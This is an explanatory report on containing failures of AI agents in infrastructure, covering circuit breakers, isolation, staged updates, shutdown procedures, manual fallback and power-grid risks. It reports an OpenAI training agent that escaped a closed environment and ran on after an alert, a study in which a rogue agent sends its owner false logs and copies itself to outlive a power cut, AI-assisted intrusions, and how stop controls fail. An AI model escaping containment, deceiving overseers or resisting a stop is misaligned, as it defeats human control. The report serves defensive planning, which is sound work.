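The false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure. At a rate of 0.01%, a check every minute gives about one false alarm a week, so replaying a year of past activity would provide a good estimate. Real incidents are too rare to measure the detection rate this way. The company would have to estimate it by simulating false invoices and other faults, and the result would depend on whether it had thought of the kinds of faults that actually occur.

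### Where the market analogy fails

A stock market can close for 15 minutes because most trades can wait, and investors still own their shares when it reopens. A power grid can't pause this way because it has to match supply with demand continuously, and users such as hospitals can't wait 15 minutes for electricity. When supply falls short, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to protect the rest.

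In infrastructure, a breaker should therefore normally halt the agents while the service continues without them. If an agent moves a water company's pumping to hours when electricity is cheap, the breaker could return the pumps to a fixed schedule. The company would pay more for electricity, but its customers would still have water. This works only if the fixed schedule is ready and suits current demand. If the company has no replacement for an agent, the breaker should restrict the agent to small, safe changes until staff can take over.

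Stock exchanges also have the advantage that every order passes through their own computers. Agents in infrastructure often belong to many organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of shared governance. One organisation may control all the agents, several may follow agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A water company can halt its own purchasing agents, while a port can refuse bookings from hauliers' agents but can't stop them from going elsewhere.

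If one port halts bookings from agents, thousands of them might turn to the next port and trigger a halt there too. Neighbouring ports could agree in advance on common thresholds and on how much diverted traffic each will accept. US stock and futures exchanges already coordinate their halts at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, so that traders can't move from a halted market to an open one.

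## Separating systems so that one failure stays local

Rate limits and circuit breakers reduce how much harm agents do before someone stops them, and separation limits how far that harm can spread. The main tools for separation, from weakest to strongest, are network segments, independent cells, one-way data flow and physical protection that no software can alter.

### Segments and cells

A network segment is a part of a network behind a firewall, which lets through only approved traffic. A water company might put its billing computers in one segment and its pump controllers in another. But exceptions to the firewall's rules build up over time. A supplier might be given remote access for a repair, and nobody removes it afterwards. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that operational technology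 (OT) often shares segments with a company's other equipment.

Agents can weaken segments further, because much of their value comes from reaching several systems. A purchasing agent that reads stock levels at the treatment works and pays invoices at head office has approved access on both sides of the firewall. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which restricts an agent's authority, its connections and the damage it can do. The company could use one agent to read stock levels and another to pay invoices, with ordinary software checking each purchase request that passes between them.

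Segments usually divide a company by function, so losing the pumping segment could still stop everyone's water. A cell is a complete copy of the service for only some of the customers. If the company had ten equal cells, each with its own pumps, controllers, agents and credentials, the failure of one would cut off a tenth of its customers. This works only if the cells are independent, because ten cells that rely on one database will all stop if that database fails.

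Isolated cells need more spare capacity than a shared system. Suppose each of ten districts normally needs 10 units of pumping capacity and occasionally 13. If each district is its own cell, they need 130 units in total. If the peaks come at random times, a shared system needs only about 110, because a busy district can use a quiet one's spare capacity. In a heatwave every district is busy at once, so a company that already plans for heatwaves would pay little extra for isolation.

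### One-way data flow

A data diode physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Typically it has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. If a plant sends its measurements out through a diode, an agent in the business network can analyse the pumps but can't use that connection to command them.

The receiving side can't request that a lost message be resent, so the plant may have to send everything more than once. Suppliers also can't repair equipment remotely through the diode. Software updates have to come in another way, often on a device that a technician carries, and that device needs its own checks. The exported data still needs protection, because CISA warns that attackers could use operational data collected in one place to plan more precise damage.

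### Protection that software can't alter

A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes its spring, whatever a computer commands. Equipment can also be sized so that it can't cause serious harm. US rules limit chlorine in drinking water to 4 milligrams per litre, which is 40 kilograms a day for a works that treats 10 million litres a day. A dosing pump that can't deliver more than 40 kilograms a day can't exceed the limit at that flow. If the flow halved at night, the same pump could dose at twice the limit, so the operator might use two smaller pumps and a mechanical switch that stops one when flow is low. Neither arrangement would help if an agent turned dosing off.

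Safety controllers offer weaker protection because they are computers. They monitor a plant separately from its ordinary controllers and shut it down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its network and tried to install malicious software, later named Triton. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attempt went wrong, and in August the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. If the attempt had succeeded, the controllers might have failed to act during a dangerous release of gas. The plant had also shut down unexpectedly in June, but nobody found the intruders then.

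A safety controller counts as independent protection only if nobody can change its program over a network. The plant can lock the switch that allows program changes, keep the key elsewhere and sound an alarm if anyone turns the switch. The same caution applies to protective relays, which disconnect faulty electrical equipment. Older relays are electromechanical, but many newer ones are small computers with network connections.

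### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Companies with separate networks can still fail together if they install the same update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Windows software. The update was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, and Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

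CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The faulty file was a different kind of update, designed to help the software recognise new attacks quickly. It went to every online machine, whatever version the customer had chosen. The file required 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, and this mismatch crashed Windows.

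Withdrawing the update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, because they couldn't start up properly to receive the correction. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since added more stages and checks to how it releases such updates, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The drawback of waiting is that new attacks can succeed against machines that don't have the update yet. Two hours was enough to notice a crash, but a subtler fault could take weeks to appear.

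### Releasing AI updates in stages

A faulty AI model may keep running but make worse decisions. Suppose a supplier has pump-scheduling agents at 1,000 sites and releases a new model to them in four steps. The table gives the chance that each of two faults has appeared at least once by the end of each step. One fault appears at any given site on one day in 100, and the other on one day in 1,000.

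| Sites with the new model | Wait before the next step | Chance that the 1-in-100 fault has appeared | Chance that the 1-in-1,000 fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 7 days | 51% | 7% |
| 100 (10%) | 7 days | Over 99.9% | 54% |
| 500 (50%) | 7 days | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| 1,000 (100%) | – | – | – |

The chance of seeing a fault at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the daily chance of the fault at one site and *n* is the number of site-days so far. The first step covers ten sites for a week, or only 70 site-days, so it misses many faults. Extending it to 30 days would raise the chance of revealing the more common fault to 95%, but the chance for the rarer one would still be only 26%. The small first step is useful mainly because it limits the damage from faults that appear quickly.

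These figures assume that faults appear independently at different sites. A fault that appears only on the hottest day of the year would hit many sites at once, and a three-week release has only about a 6% chance of including that day. The supplier could test the new model on records of past heatwaves and storms before releasing it. It could also leave some sites on the old model until the new one has been through a summer and a winter. The first ten sites should vary in weather and equipment, and staff at each should be able to manage without the agent.

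Someone also has to recognise the fault. This is easier while some sites still use the old model, because staff can compare energy use, pressure and alarms at those sites with those at the updated sites.

*AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier's model update may never enter the utility's process for approving changes. A utility can't roll out an update in stages if it doesn't know about it, so contracts should require notice of updates. They should also let the utility update one site at a time and keep the old model on site, so that staff can restore it even if the supplier's servers are down. Urgent security fixes may need a faster schedule, but they should still go to a few sites first, because an attacker can take over the update system itself. This happened in 2017 with NotPetya, destructive software that spread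 from a Ukrainian accounting program.

### When a second model helps

A staged release eventually puts the same model everywhere. To reduce the risk of a common-mode failure, the water company could run five of its ten cells on one model and five on another. Suppose each model fails 1% of the time and takes down every cell that uses it.

| | One model in all ten cells | Two models that fail independently | Two models that share half their failures |
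|---|---|---|---|
| No cells down | 99% | 98.01% | 98.5% |
| Five cells down | 0% | 1.98% | 1% |
| All ten cells down | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The second model makes total failures rarer but partial failures more common. This is an improvement if five cells can provide the minimum service level. But if the company needs seven cells, the second model increases the time the service falls short from 1% to between 1.5% and 2%. The company should therefore work out how many cells it needs before paying for a second model.

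Nobody has measured how much the failures of different models overlap in infrastructure. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, programs written by different AI systems failed together nearly four times as often as chance would predict. A similar ratio here would raise the chance of losing all ten cells from 0.01% to only about 0.04%. The simulated markets described earlier suggest that strong models may overlap more than this.

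The second model could instead check the first one's work. Suppose purchasing agents make 6,000 payments a day and get 60 wrong. A checking model that has the same error rate and shares half their mistakes would catch 30 of the wrong payments, let 30 through and object to 30 correct ones. Staff would have to review 60 payments a day to halve the errors. Comparing invoices with delivery records, as in the earlier circuit breaker example, might do better at lower cost.

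Using two models means two contracts, two sets of tests and two staged releases, and staff have to learn how each model tends to fail. It also gives attackers two products in which to look for weaknesses, though a weakness in one would expose only half the cells.

### Intrusions that tested separation

In May 2021 criminals encrypted data on the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. No evidence emerged that they had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline, but managers couldn't rule it out in time, so the company shut the pipeline down and didn't begin restarting it for five days. Panic buying emptied many filling stations in the south-east. Press reports said the company had also lost its billing system. To keep operating after a similar attack, a company needs a quick way to confirm that its control systems are clean,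 and a way to record deliveries on site and send the bills later.

In January 2026, an attacker using AI broke into the business network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. SecurityWeek described this as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped investigate, found that Anthropic's Claude carried out much of the technical work. The attacker then tried and failed to get into the utility's operational technology. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI quickly identified the industrial systems and began planning ways to reach them, without prior information about such equipment. Operators therefore can't count on unfamiliar equipment to slow an intruder down.

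Zorz (2026) reported in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that a British power plant was offline for four days in July 2026. The shutdown had no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply. Energy minister Michael Shanks said the incident involved a "small-scale energy generator". A grid with many generators is somewhat like a set of cells, because the others can replace the output of a small one. But Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* noted that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown, so it is unclear whether separation stopped the attackers from going further or they never tried.

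Attackers also targeted more than 100 US water systems with internet-exposed equipment that month, according to a CISA count that Kovacs reported in *CISA* (2026). Axios reported that one common type of device played a key role, and that US officials had warned of attackers using AI-generated code against it. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water. Each attack stayed local, as it would in a system divided into cells, but the utilities shared a weakness that let attackers hit many of them at once.

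### What the December 2026 test means for the perimeter

Many organisations rely heavily on the perimeter between their own systems and the outside world, and trust whatever is inside it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, makes this approach look much riskier. It describes a test on a simulated company network, the hardest AISI had built, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

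Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold, although they had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate networks, and it simulated business computers, not a power station or a waterworks.

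Industrial systems are still within reach of AI agents, however. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed AISI's simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra also passed only 52% of that evaluation's detection-evasion tests, so a security team that monitors its network may still have a good chance of catching an intruder.

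The extra access matters less for a design that already assumes an intruder will get in. The test is strong evidence that an intruder with a foothold could cheaply take over the rest of a network if nobody is watching. At the median cost, an attacker could make 100 such attempts at once for $16,800. A company that relies on its perimeter can reduce the danger by having each internal system check every request and giving each cell its own credentials. It also needs people who can cut the connections between segments at any hour, because an attack that takes 15 hours could begin and end over a weekend.

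The perimeter is still worth strengthening. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published alongside the results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026): organisations should expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Operators of industrial equipment often can't install fixes that quickly, because they may have to stop a pump or turbine to update its controller. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that they should therefore concentrate on reducing exposure, which they can control. For example, a water company can disconnect a pump controller from the internet this week even if it can't update the controller until the next maintenance shutdown.

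## Stopping agents and running the service by hand

Separating systems keeps a failure local, but someone still has to stop the agents in the part that failed and keep its customers supplied. Stopping them usually takes several actions by different people, because each action on its own leaves something running. If the agents were doing essential work, that work stops too, so an operator has to plan the halt and the replacement together.

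### The stopping sequence

An operator can stop agents in five steps, starting with the one that is easiest to reverse.

| Step | Who usually decides | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new actions | Shift supervisor, or an automatic breaker | Actions already sent; the agent's own program |
| Revoke credentials | Security staff | Tokens that haven't expired; accounts nobody knew about |
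| Isolate the network | Network staff, with the site manager | Agents inside the isolated part; connections missing from the plans |
| Shut down the computing | Data centre or cloud company; the model's provider | Copies on other companies' machines |
| Cut the power | Whoever runs the building; a court or utility if they refuse | Backup generators; changes already made in other systems |

A supervisor can lift a mistaken pause in a minute, while restarting a data centre takes much longer. Cutting power can also corrupt the logs that investigators need, so staff should copy them first if there is time. If an attacker is steering the agents, it makes sense to pause them, revoke their access and isolate them at the same time, because going step by step gives the attacker time to react.

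No single step is sure to stop an agent, because different companies control different parts of it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places to halt an agent, including the model, the server running the agent's program and the connections to its tools. Stopping the model leaves the program running and does not recall instructions already sent to other systems. If one tool is blocked, the program may try another. Perez found no law in force that provides for a halt at several of these places at once, and proposes that the companies involved agree on a plan before the agent goes into service. Infrastructure operators can already write such a plan into their contracts, including a telephone number where each company can be reached at night.

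Staff also need to check that a halt has worked. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company's system can block an agent's conversation, but that a "paused" status confirms only that the block was registered, not that the agent stopped. The block also doesn't undo earlier actions. Some types of request produce an alert without an automatic stop, and the system doesn't cover others. A utility that buys a product built on an OpenAI model should ask the vendor whether the product's requests can trigger an automatic stop, only an alert, or neither.

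### Unfinished transactions

Suppose the water company's 2,000 purchasing agents make 2,000 payments a minute and each payment takes 90 seconds to go through, so about 3,000 are in progress at any moment. When a supervisor pauses the agents, some of these payments will go through, some will fail, and staff won't immediately know which. If the agents then restart and repeat every payment that lacks a receipt, they will pay some suppliers twice. A unique reference number on each payment prevents this, provided the bank refuses any number it has already processed.

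Physical work is harder to interrupt safely. An agent switching between two pumps might be stopped after it has shut off the first but before it has started the second. The pump controller could prevent this by blocking the agent from shutting off the first pump until the second is running. In chemical plants, an abrupt stop can itself cause a hazardous release, so trained staff shut equipment down in a fixed order.

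The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act doesn't define that state. The operator therefore has to define it for each agent. At the water company, for example, the pumps might hold their current speed for ten minutes and then return to a fixed schedule.

### The September 2026 shutdown failure

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from a closed environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) takes its timings from the company's own report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff shut it down manually, about two and a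 half hours after the alert.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), procedures OpenAI announced in August required staff to pause a run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Following that rule would have stopped the run about 42 minutes after the first query instead of 162, while instant detection alone would have saved only 12 minutes.

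The automatic stop and the employee were meant to back each other up, but neither halted the run promptly. One improvement is a timer that starts with the alert and halts the agents when it runs out, unless a named person extends it. The timer should run on a separate system from the agents and their monitor, and staff should regularly let it run out to check that it works.

The incident appears to have done little direct harm, but it led OpenAI to stop all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the August safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had restarted by 23 October, four weeks after the company announced the pause, with tighter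 security and no internet access. A water company can't suspend pumping the way an AI developer can suspend training.

### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, examined whether US authorities could cut the power to a rogue AI system. It concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If the companies involved refused to stop the system, the realistic route would be a court order. The study calls cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

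Electricity law is part of the problem. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explained that the rules for the power grid don't cover an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. By the time a court acted, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

There are practical obstacles too. Officials would first have to find the right building, which could be one of many smaller sites because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Data centres also have backup power designed to keep them running when the grid fails, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it worked.

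The study covers a fairly narrow case, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable machines and can't quickly move to others. In its main example, an agent running in a rented data centre breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending its owner false logs. In a national emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The study also doesn't apply to a company switching off its own equipment. A water company whose agents run in its own building can open the breaker itself, as long as it also disconnects the batteries and generators. If the agents run in someone else's data centre, the water company needs the data centre operator's cooperation.

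### Proposals for a more reliable stop

Operators can avoid depending on an urgent order by making disconnection the default. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. An agent can't keep them running by blocking a stop command, because none is needed, but it might deceive the people who decide on renewal.

This design can also halt healthy agents if a connection is lost or someone forgets a renewal, just as a registry failure does when tokens are short-lived. An operator can accept that if the pumps then return automatically to their fixed schedule, but without such a fallback, a forgotten renewal could cut off the water.

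*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that work against their operators. If agents are accidentally interacting too fast for people to follow, an automatic breaker that resets quickly may be enough, because the problem ends once the systems are separated. An AI system working against its operators will adapt, so people have to escalate in planned stages and remove the threat before reconnecting anything, or the incident will start again. The framework is about catastrophes and extends to shutting down national power supplies, but the distinction is useful for smaller incidents too.

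An operator rarely knows in the first few minutes which kind of incident it has. The same payments could come from a bad software update or a hijacker. The initial pause should therefore be the same for both, but the restart should wait until staff have ruled out or removed an adversary.

A stop control only helps if someone uses it. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. In incidents that involved agents or physical harm and where a stop would have been possible, the usual obstacle was that nobody had the technical means. News reports may omit some successful stops, so the true share of incidents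 without a stop could be lower.

Perez proposes manual controls that anyone at the equipment can use without a password. Whether this is wise depends on what the control does. Pressing a button by mistake is fairly harmless if it returns the pumps to a fixed schedule, but not if it stops them. Remote stop commands need stronger checks, because an attacker who could fake one could easily shut down the service.

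### When stopping the agents is an outage

The hardest case is an agent that runs the service itself. If staff stop it with no replacement ready, they cause the failure they were trying to prevent. Managers who know this will hesitate, and the agent will do more harm while they decide.

A tested fallback can justify halting agents on much weaker evidence. Suppose the water company's agents may be paying false invoices at $1 million a minute, and managers can either halt them now or investigate for an hour first. If the alarm is real, waiting costs $60 million. If a halt costs $3 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real incident is above 5%. If a tested fallback reduces the cost of a halt to $300,000, that threshold falls to 0.5%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown in a national emergency if they know the country can cope with it.

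In December 2025, CISA advised keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, but this advice isn't binding. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service, set for each sector, while their AI is stopped.

Conventional automation is usually the better replacement where it exists, because it works at the speed of the equipment and needs few people. A float switch can start a pump when a tank runs low. But the old controls must be independent of the agent. If a misaligned agent can edit a fixed pumping schedule, the agent may have corrupted the schedule before anyone needs it. The schedule can also go out of date, for example if the town has grown since engineers wrote it.

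Staff who take over by hand also need to know what the agent was doing. An hourly printout of tank levels, running pumps and outstanding orders would give them a starting point if the computers were down. Perez similarly recommends keeping offline copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them.

### Ukraine in 2015 and Norsk Hydro in 2019

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

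The crews could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the staff were used to operating them. The task was also simple, and the rest of Ukraine's grid was still live. Restarting a grid that has gone completely dark is much harder. Repairing the automation took far longer than restoring the power. Two months later, US investigators reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints, so a manual fallback may have to last for months after power is restored.

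On 19 March 2019, criminals encrypted files across the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, affecting about 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries. The company refused to pay a ransom. Employees worked from paper, and some plants brought back retired workers to help run machines the old way. Its smelters kept going with more manual work, and its hydroelectric plants ran normally on separate computer systems.

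Output varied widely within the company. The division that makes shaped aluminium products ran at about half its usual output in the first days and at 70% to 80% after a week, except for one unit that was almost at a standstill. Norsk Hydro rebuilt its systems from backups but had to postpone its quarterly results by about a month, and the attack cost it more than $60 million. Its experience shows that a large company can work by hand for weeks, though at reduced output and great expense.

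Both cases may make manual operation look easier than it will be in future. The Ukrainian crews and Norsk Hydro's retired workers had learned their jobs before the work was computerized. A service designed around AI agents may have no manual controls and no staff who have ever run it by hand.

### How people lose the skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 article, "Ironies of Automation". Automation leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but they lose skills they don't use, and they get control only when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by doing the work manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need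 the most spending on training.

Later evidence mostly supports Bainbridge. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but many had trouble tracking the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. This is worrying for infrastructure because an agent mainly takes over planning and judgement.

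A 2025 study suggests that doctors' skills can fade within months of starting to use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

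AI can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others, and they weren't significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code.

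None of these studies involved people running infrastructure with AI agents, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but its direction seems clear enough to plan for. Bainbridge suggested giving operators direct control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that wasn't possible. The water company could have its staff schedule the pumps themselves one morning a week, with the agent's controls off. New employees would benefit most, because otherwise they might never schedule the pumps by hand.

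### Working through the backlog

Even a good manual fallback usually handles only a fraction of the normal work, and the rest piles up. Suppose agents at a company process 50,000 jobs a day, such as orders, repairs and payments, and staff can do 4,000 by hand. Each day without agents adds 46,000 jobs to the backlog, which reaches 138,000 after three days. If the agents can then do 60,000 jobs a day, 50,000 of those are new work, leaving 10,000 a day for the backlog. Clearing it takes about 14 days. The general formula is:

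**days to clear = days of outage × (normal daily jobs − daily jobs by hand) ÷ spare daily jobs after restart**

In this example, each day of outage causes 4.6 days of catching up. The table shows how different improvements would help.

| Improvement | Backlog at restart | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138,000 | 13.8 |
| Staff can do 8,000 jobs a day by hand | 126,000 | 12.6 |
| Customers withdraw 30% of the waiting jobs | 96,600 | 9.7 |
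| The outage ends a day sooner | 92,000 | 9.2 |
| Spare capacity after restart is 20,000 jobs a day | 138,000 | 6.9 |

Doubling the manual workforce saves little more than a day. Manual staff are mainly useful for keeping essential work going, so the company should base staffing on the number of essential jobs, not the total. If 3,000 of the 50,000 daily jobs are essential, staff who can do 4,000 a day are enough. If 6,000 are essential, the same staff leave 2,000 of them undone every day, and the company needs more people or has to lower its minimum service level.

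Suppose one person can do 40 jobs a day. The company then needs 100 people on duty, or 140 on the roster if each works five days a week and the service runs for seven. These people probably do other work now that the agents handle these jobs. If a tenth of them leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 67 will remain after seven years. Even if they work as fast as before, they could do about 1,900 jobs a day, well below the 3,000 essential ones.

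Drills can reveal this decline before an emergency does. Half a day of practice every three months for 140 people takes 280 working days a year, roughly the time of one or two full-time employees. The useful measurement is how many jobs staff finish in an hour, because a plan that assumes 40 a day fails if out-of-practice staff manage 20. Some drills should run longer than a single shift, because the outage in this example lasts 72 hours and few organisations in the SANS survey could fully sustain manual work for that long.

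The order of work matters as much as the amount. If the agents restart with the oldest jobs and complete 60,000 a day, a new urgent request will wait 2.3 days behind 138,000 others. The company should sort jobs by the harm a delay would cause, and agree on the categories beforehand so tired staff don't have to argue about them. Some old jobs need checking before anyone does them. A customer whose repair is three days late may have hired someone else, and a pump setting chosen on Monday may be wrong by Thursday.

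Staff also have to enter the 12,000 jobs they did on paper, or the agents may do them again. At five minutes each, this takes 1,000 hours, so entering records throughout the outage is worthwhile if any working computer is available.

The 14-day estimate assumes that the agents go straight back to 120% of their normal workload, which is risky just after they have failed. If the company runs them at half speed for two days, at 30,000 jobs a day, while staff keep doing 4,000 by hand, the backlog grows to 170,000. Clearing it then takes another 17 days, or 19 in all. The five extra days are often worth it to find out whether the fault is gone, but the company has to keep its manual teams in place during the slow restart in case the agents have to stop again.

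## Power grids

Power grids store very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Software that switches many devices on or off together can upset that balance faster than a person can react, even if each device is doing something harmless, such as charging a car.

### How fast the frequency falls

A grid's frequency is the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, about 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The generators in conventional power stations spin in step with it. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Inertia is the machines' resistance to changes in speed, and it gives other equipment time to correct the imbalance. Solar panels and batteries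 connect through electronics, which add no inertia unless they are programmed to imitate it.

The frequency starts to change at this rate:

**initial rate (Hz per second) = power imbalance × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)**

The factor of 2 appears because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of the stored energy.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 120 gigawatt-seconds, roughly the minimum that Britain's grid operator adopted in 2024. AI agents that manage car charging respond to the same price drop by together switching on a million 7 kW chargers in the same second. Demand jumps by 7 gigawatts (GW), and the frequency starts falling at 7 × 50 ÷ (2 × 120), or about 1.5 Hz a second. The table shows how this rate changes with the number of chargers.

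| Chargers switched on together | Extra demand | Initial fall | Time to reach 48.8 Hz if nothing responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.7 GW | 0.15 Hz a second | 8 seconds |
| 257,000 | 1.8 GW | 0.4 Hz a second | 3 seconds |
| 686,000 | 4.8 GW | 1 Hz a second | 1.2 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 7 GW | 1.5 Hz a second | 0.8 seconds |

Britain plans its reserves to cope with a sudden loss of up to 1.8 GW of supply, which has the same effect as 257,000 chargers starting at once. Small generators typically have relays that disconnect them if the frequency changes by more than 1 Hz a second for half a second, so 700,000 chargers starting at once could also cause a loss of supply by disconnecting these generators. If the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, other relays start cutting off customers. The fastest reserves, mostly batteries, take up to a second to reach full output. With a million chargers, the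 first customers would lose power before those reserves reached full output, and the reserves would also be far too small.

### Random delays

If each charger instead waits for a random time of up to 600 seconds, demand rises by the same 7 GW at about 12 megawatts (MW) a second. That is slow enough for reserves and power stations to start responding, although 700 MW a minute for ten minutes is still a steep rise. The operator still has to supply the full 7 GW by the end, so it also needs advance notice of the charging or a limit on the total.

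The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a delay of this kind in Britain. A home or workplace charger must normally wait a random time of up to 600 seconds. It must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, which would slow the rise in the example to about 4 MW a second. The regulations define peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Without the delay, chargers set to avoid those hours could all start at 10 p.m.

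The rule has two weaknesses as a defence against misbehaving agents. Chargers must allow the maximum delay to be changed remotely, so an attacker who gained that access might reduce it to almost nothing. And according to *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a guide by the charger manufacturer myenergi, the delay doesn't apply to chargers that are providing demand response, which means changing their consumption at the request of a grid company or energy supplier. Demand response has to be fast to be useful, but it also puts many chargers under one controlling system, so they can fail together.

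### Attacks through household devices

An attacker could deliberately switch on a million devices. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated five kinds of attack using hijacked internet-connected air conditioners, heaters and similar appliances. In the most alarming result, a 1% rise in demand on a model of Poland's grid at its 2008 summer peak overloaded power lines and started a cascade that cut off 86% of demand. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners.

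A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) argued in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that this work had left out much of the equipment that protects real grids. When they added it to a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, simulated attacks could still split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers, but the protection prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of cases.

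*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) challenged that reassuring conclusion. It found that an attacker who knew more about the grid and its current state could launch more sophisticated attacks than the earlier studies had considered. An AI agent that schedules thousands of batteries may already have some of this information, because it needs to know about prices and local congestion to do its job. An attacker who took over the agent would gain both the information and control of the batteries.

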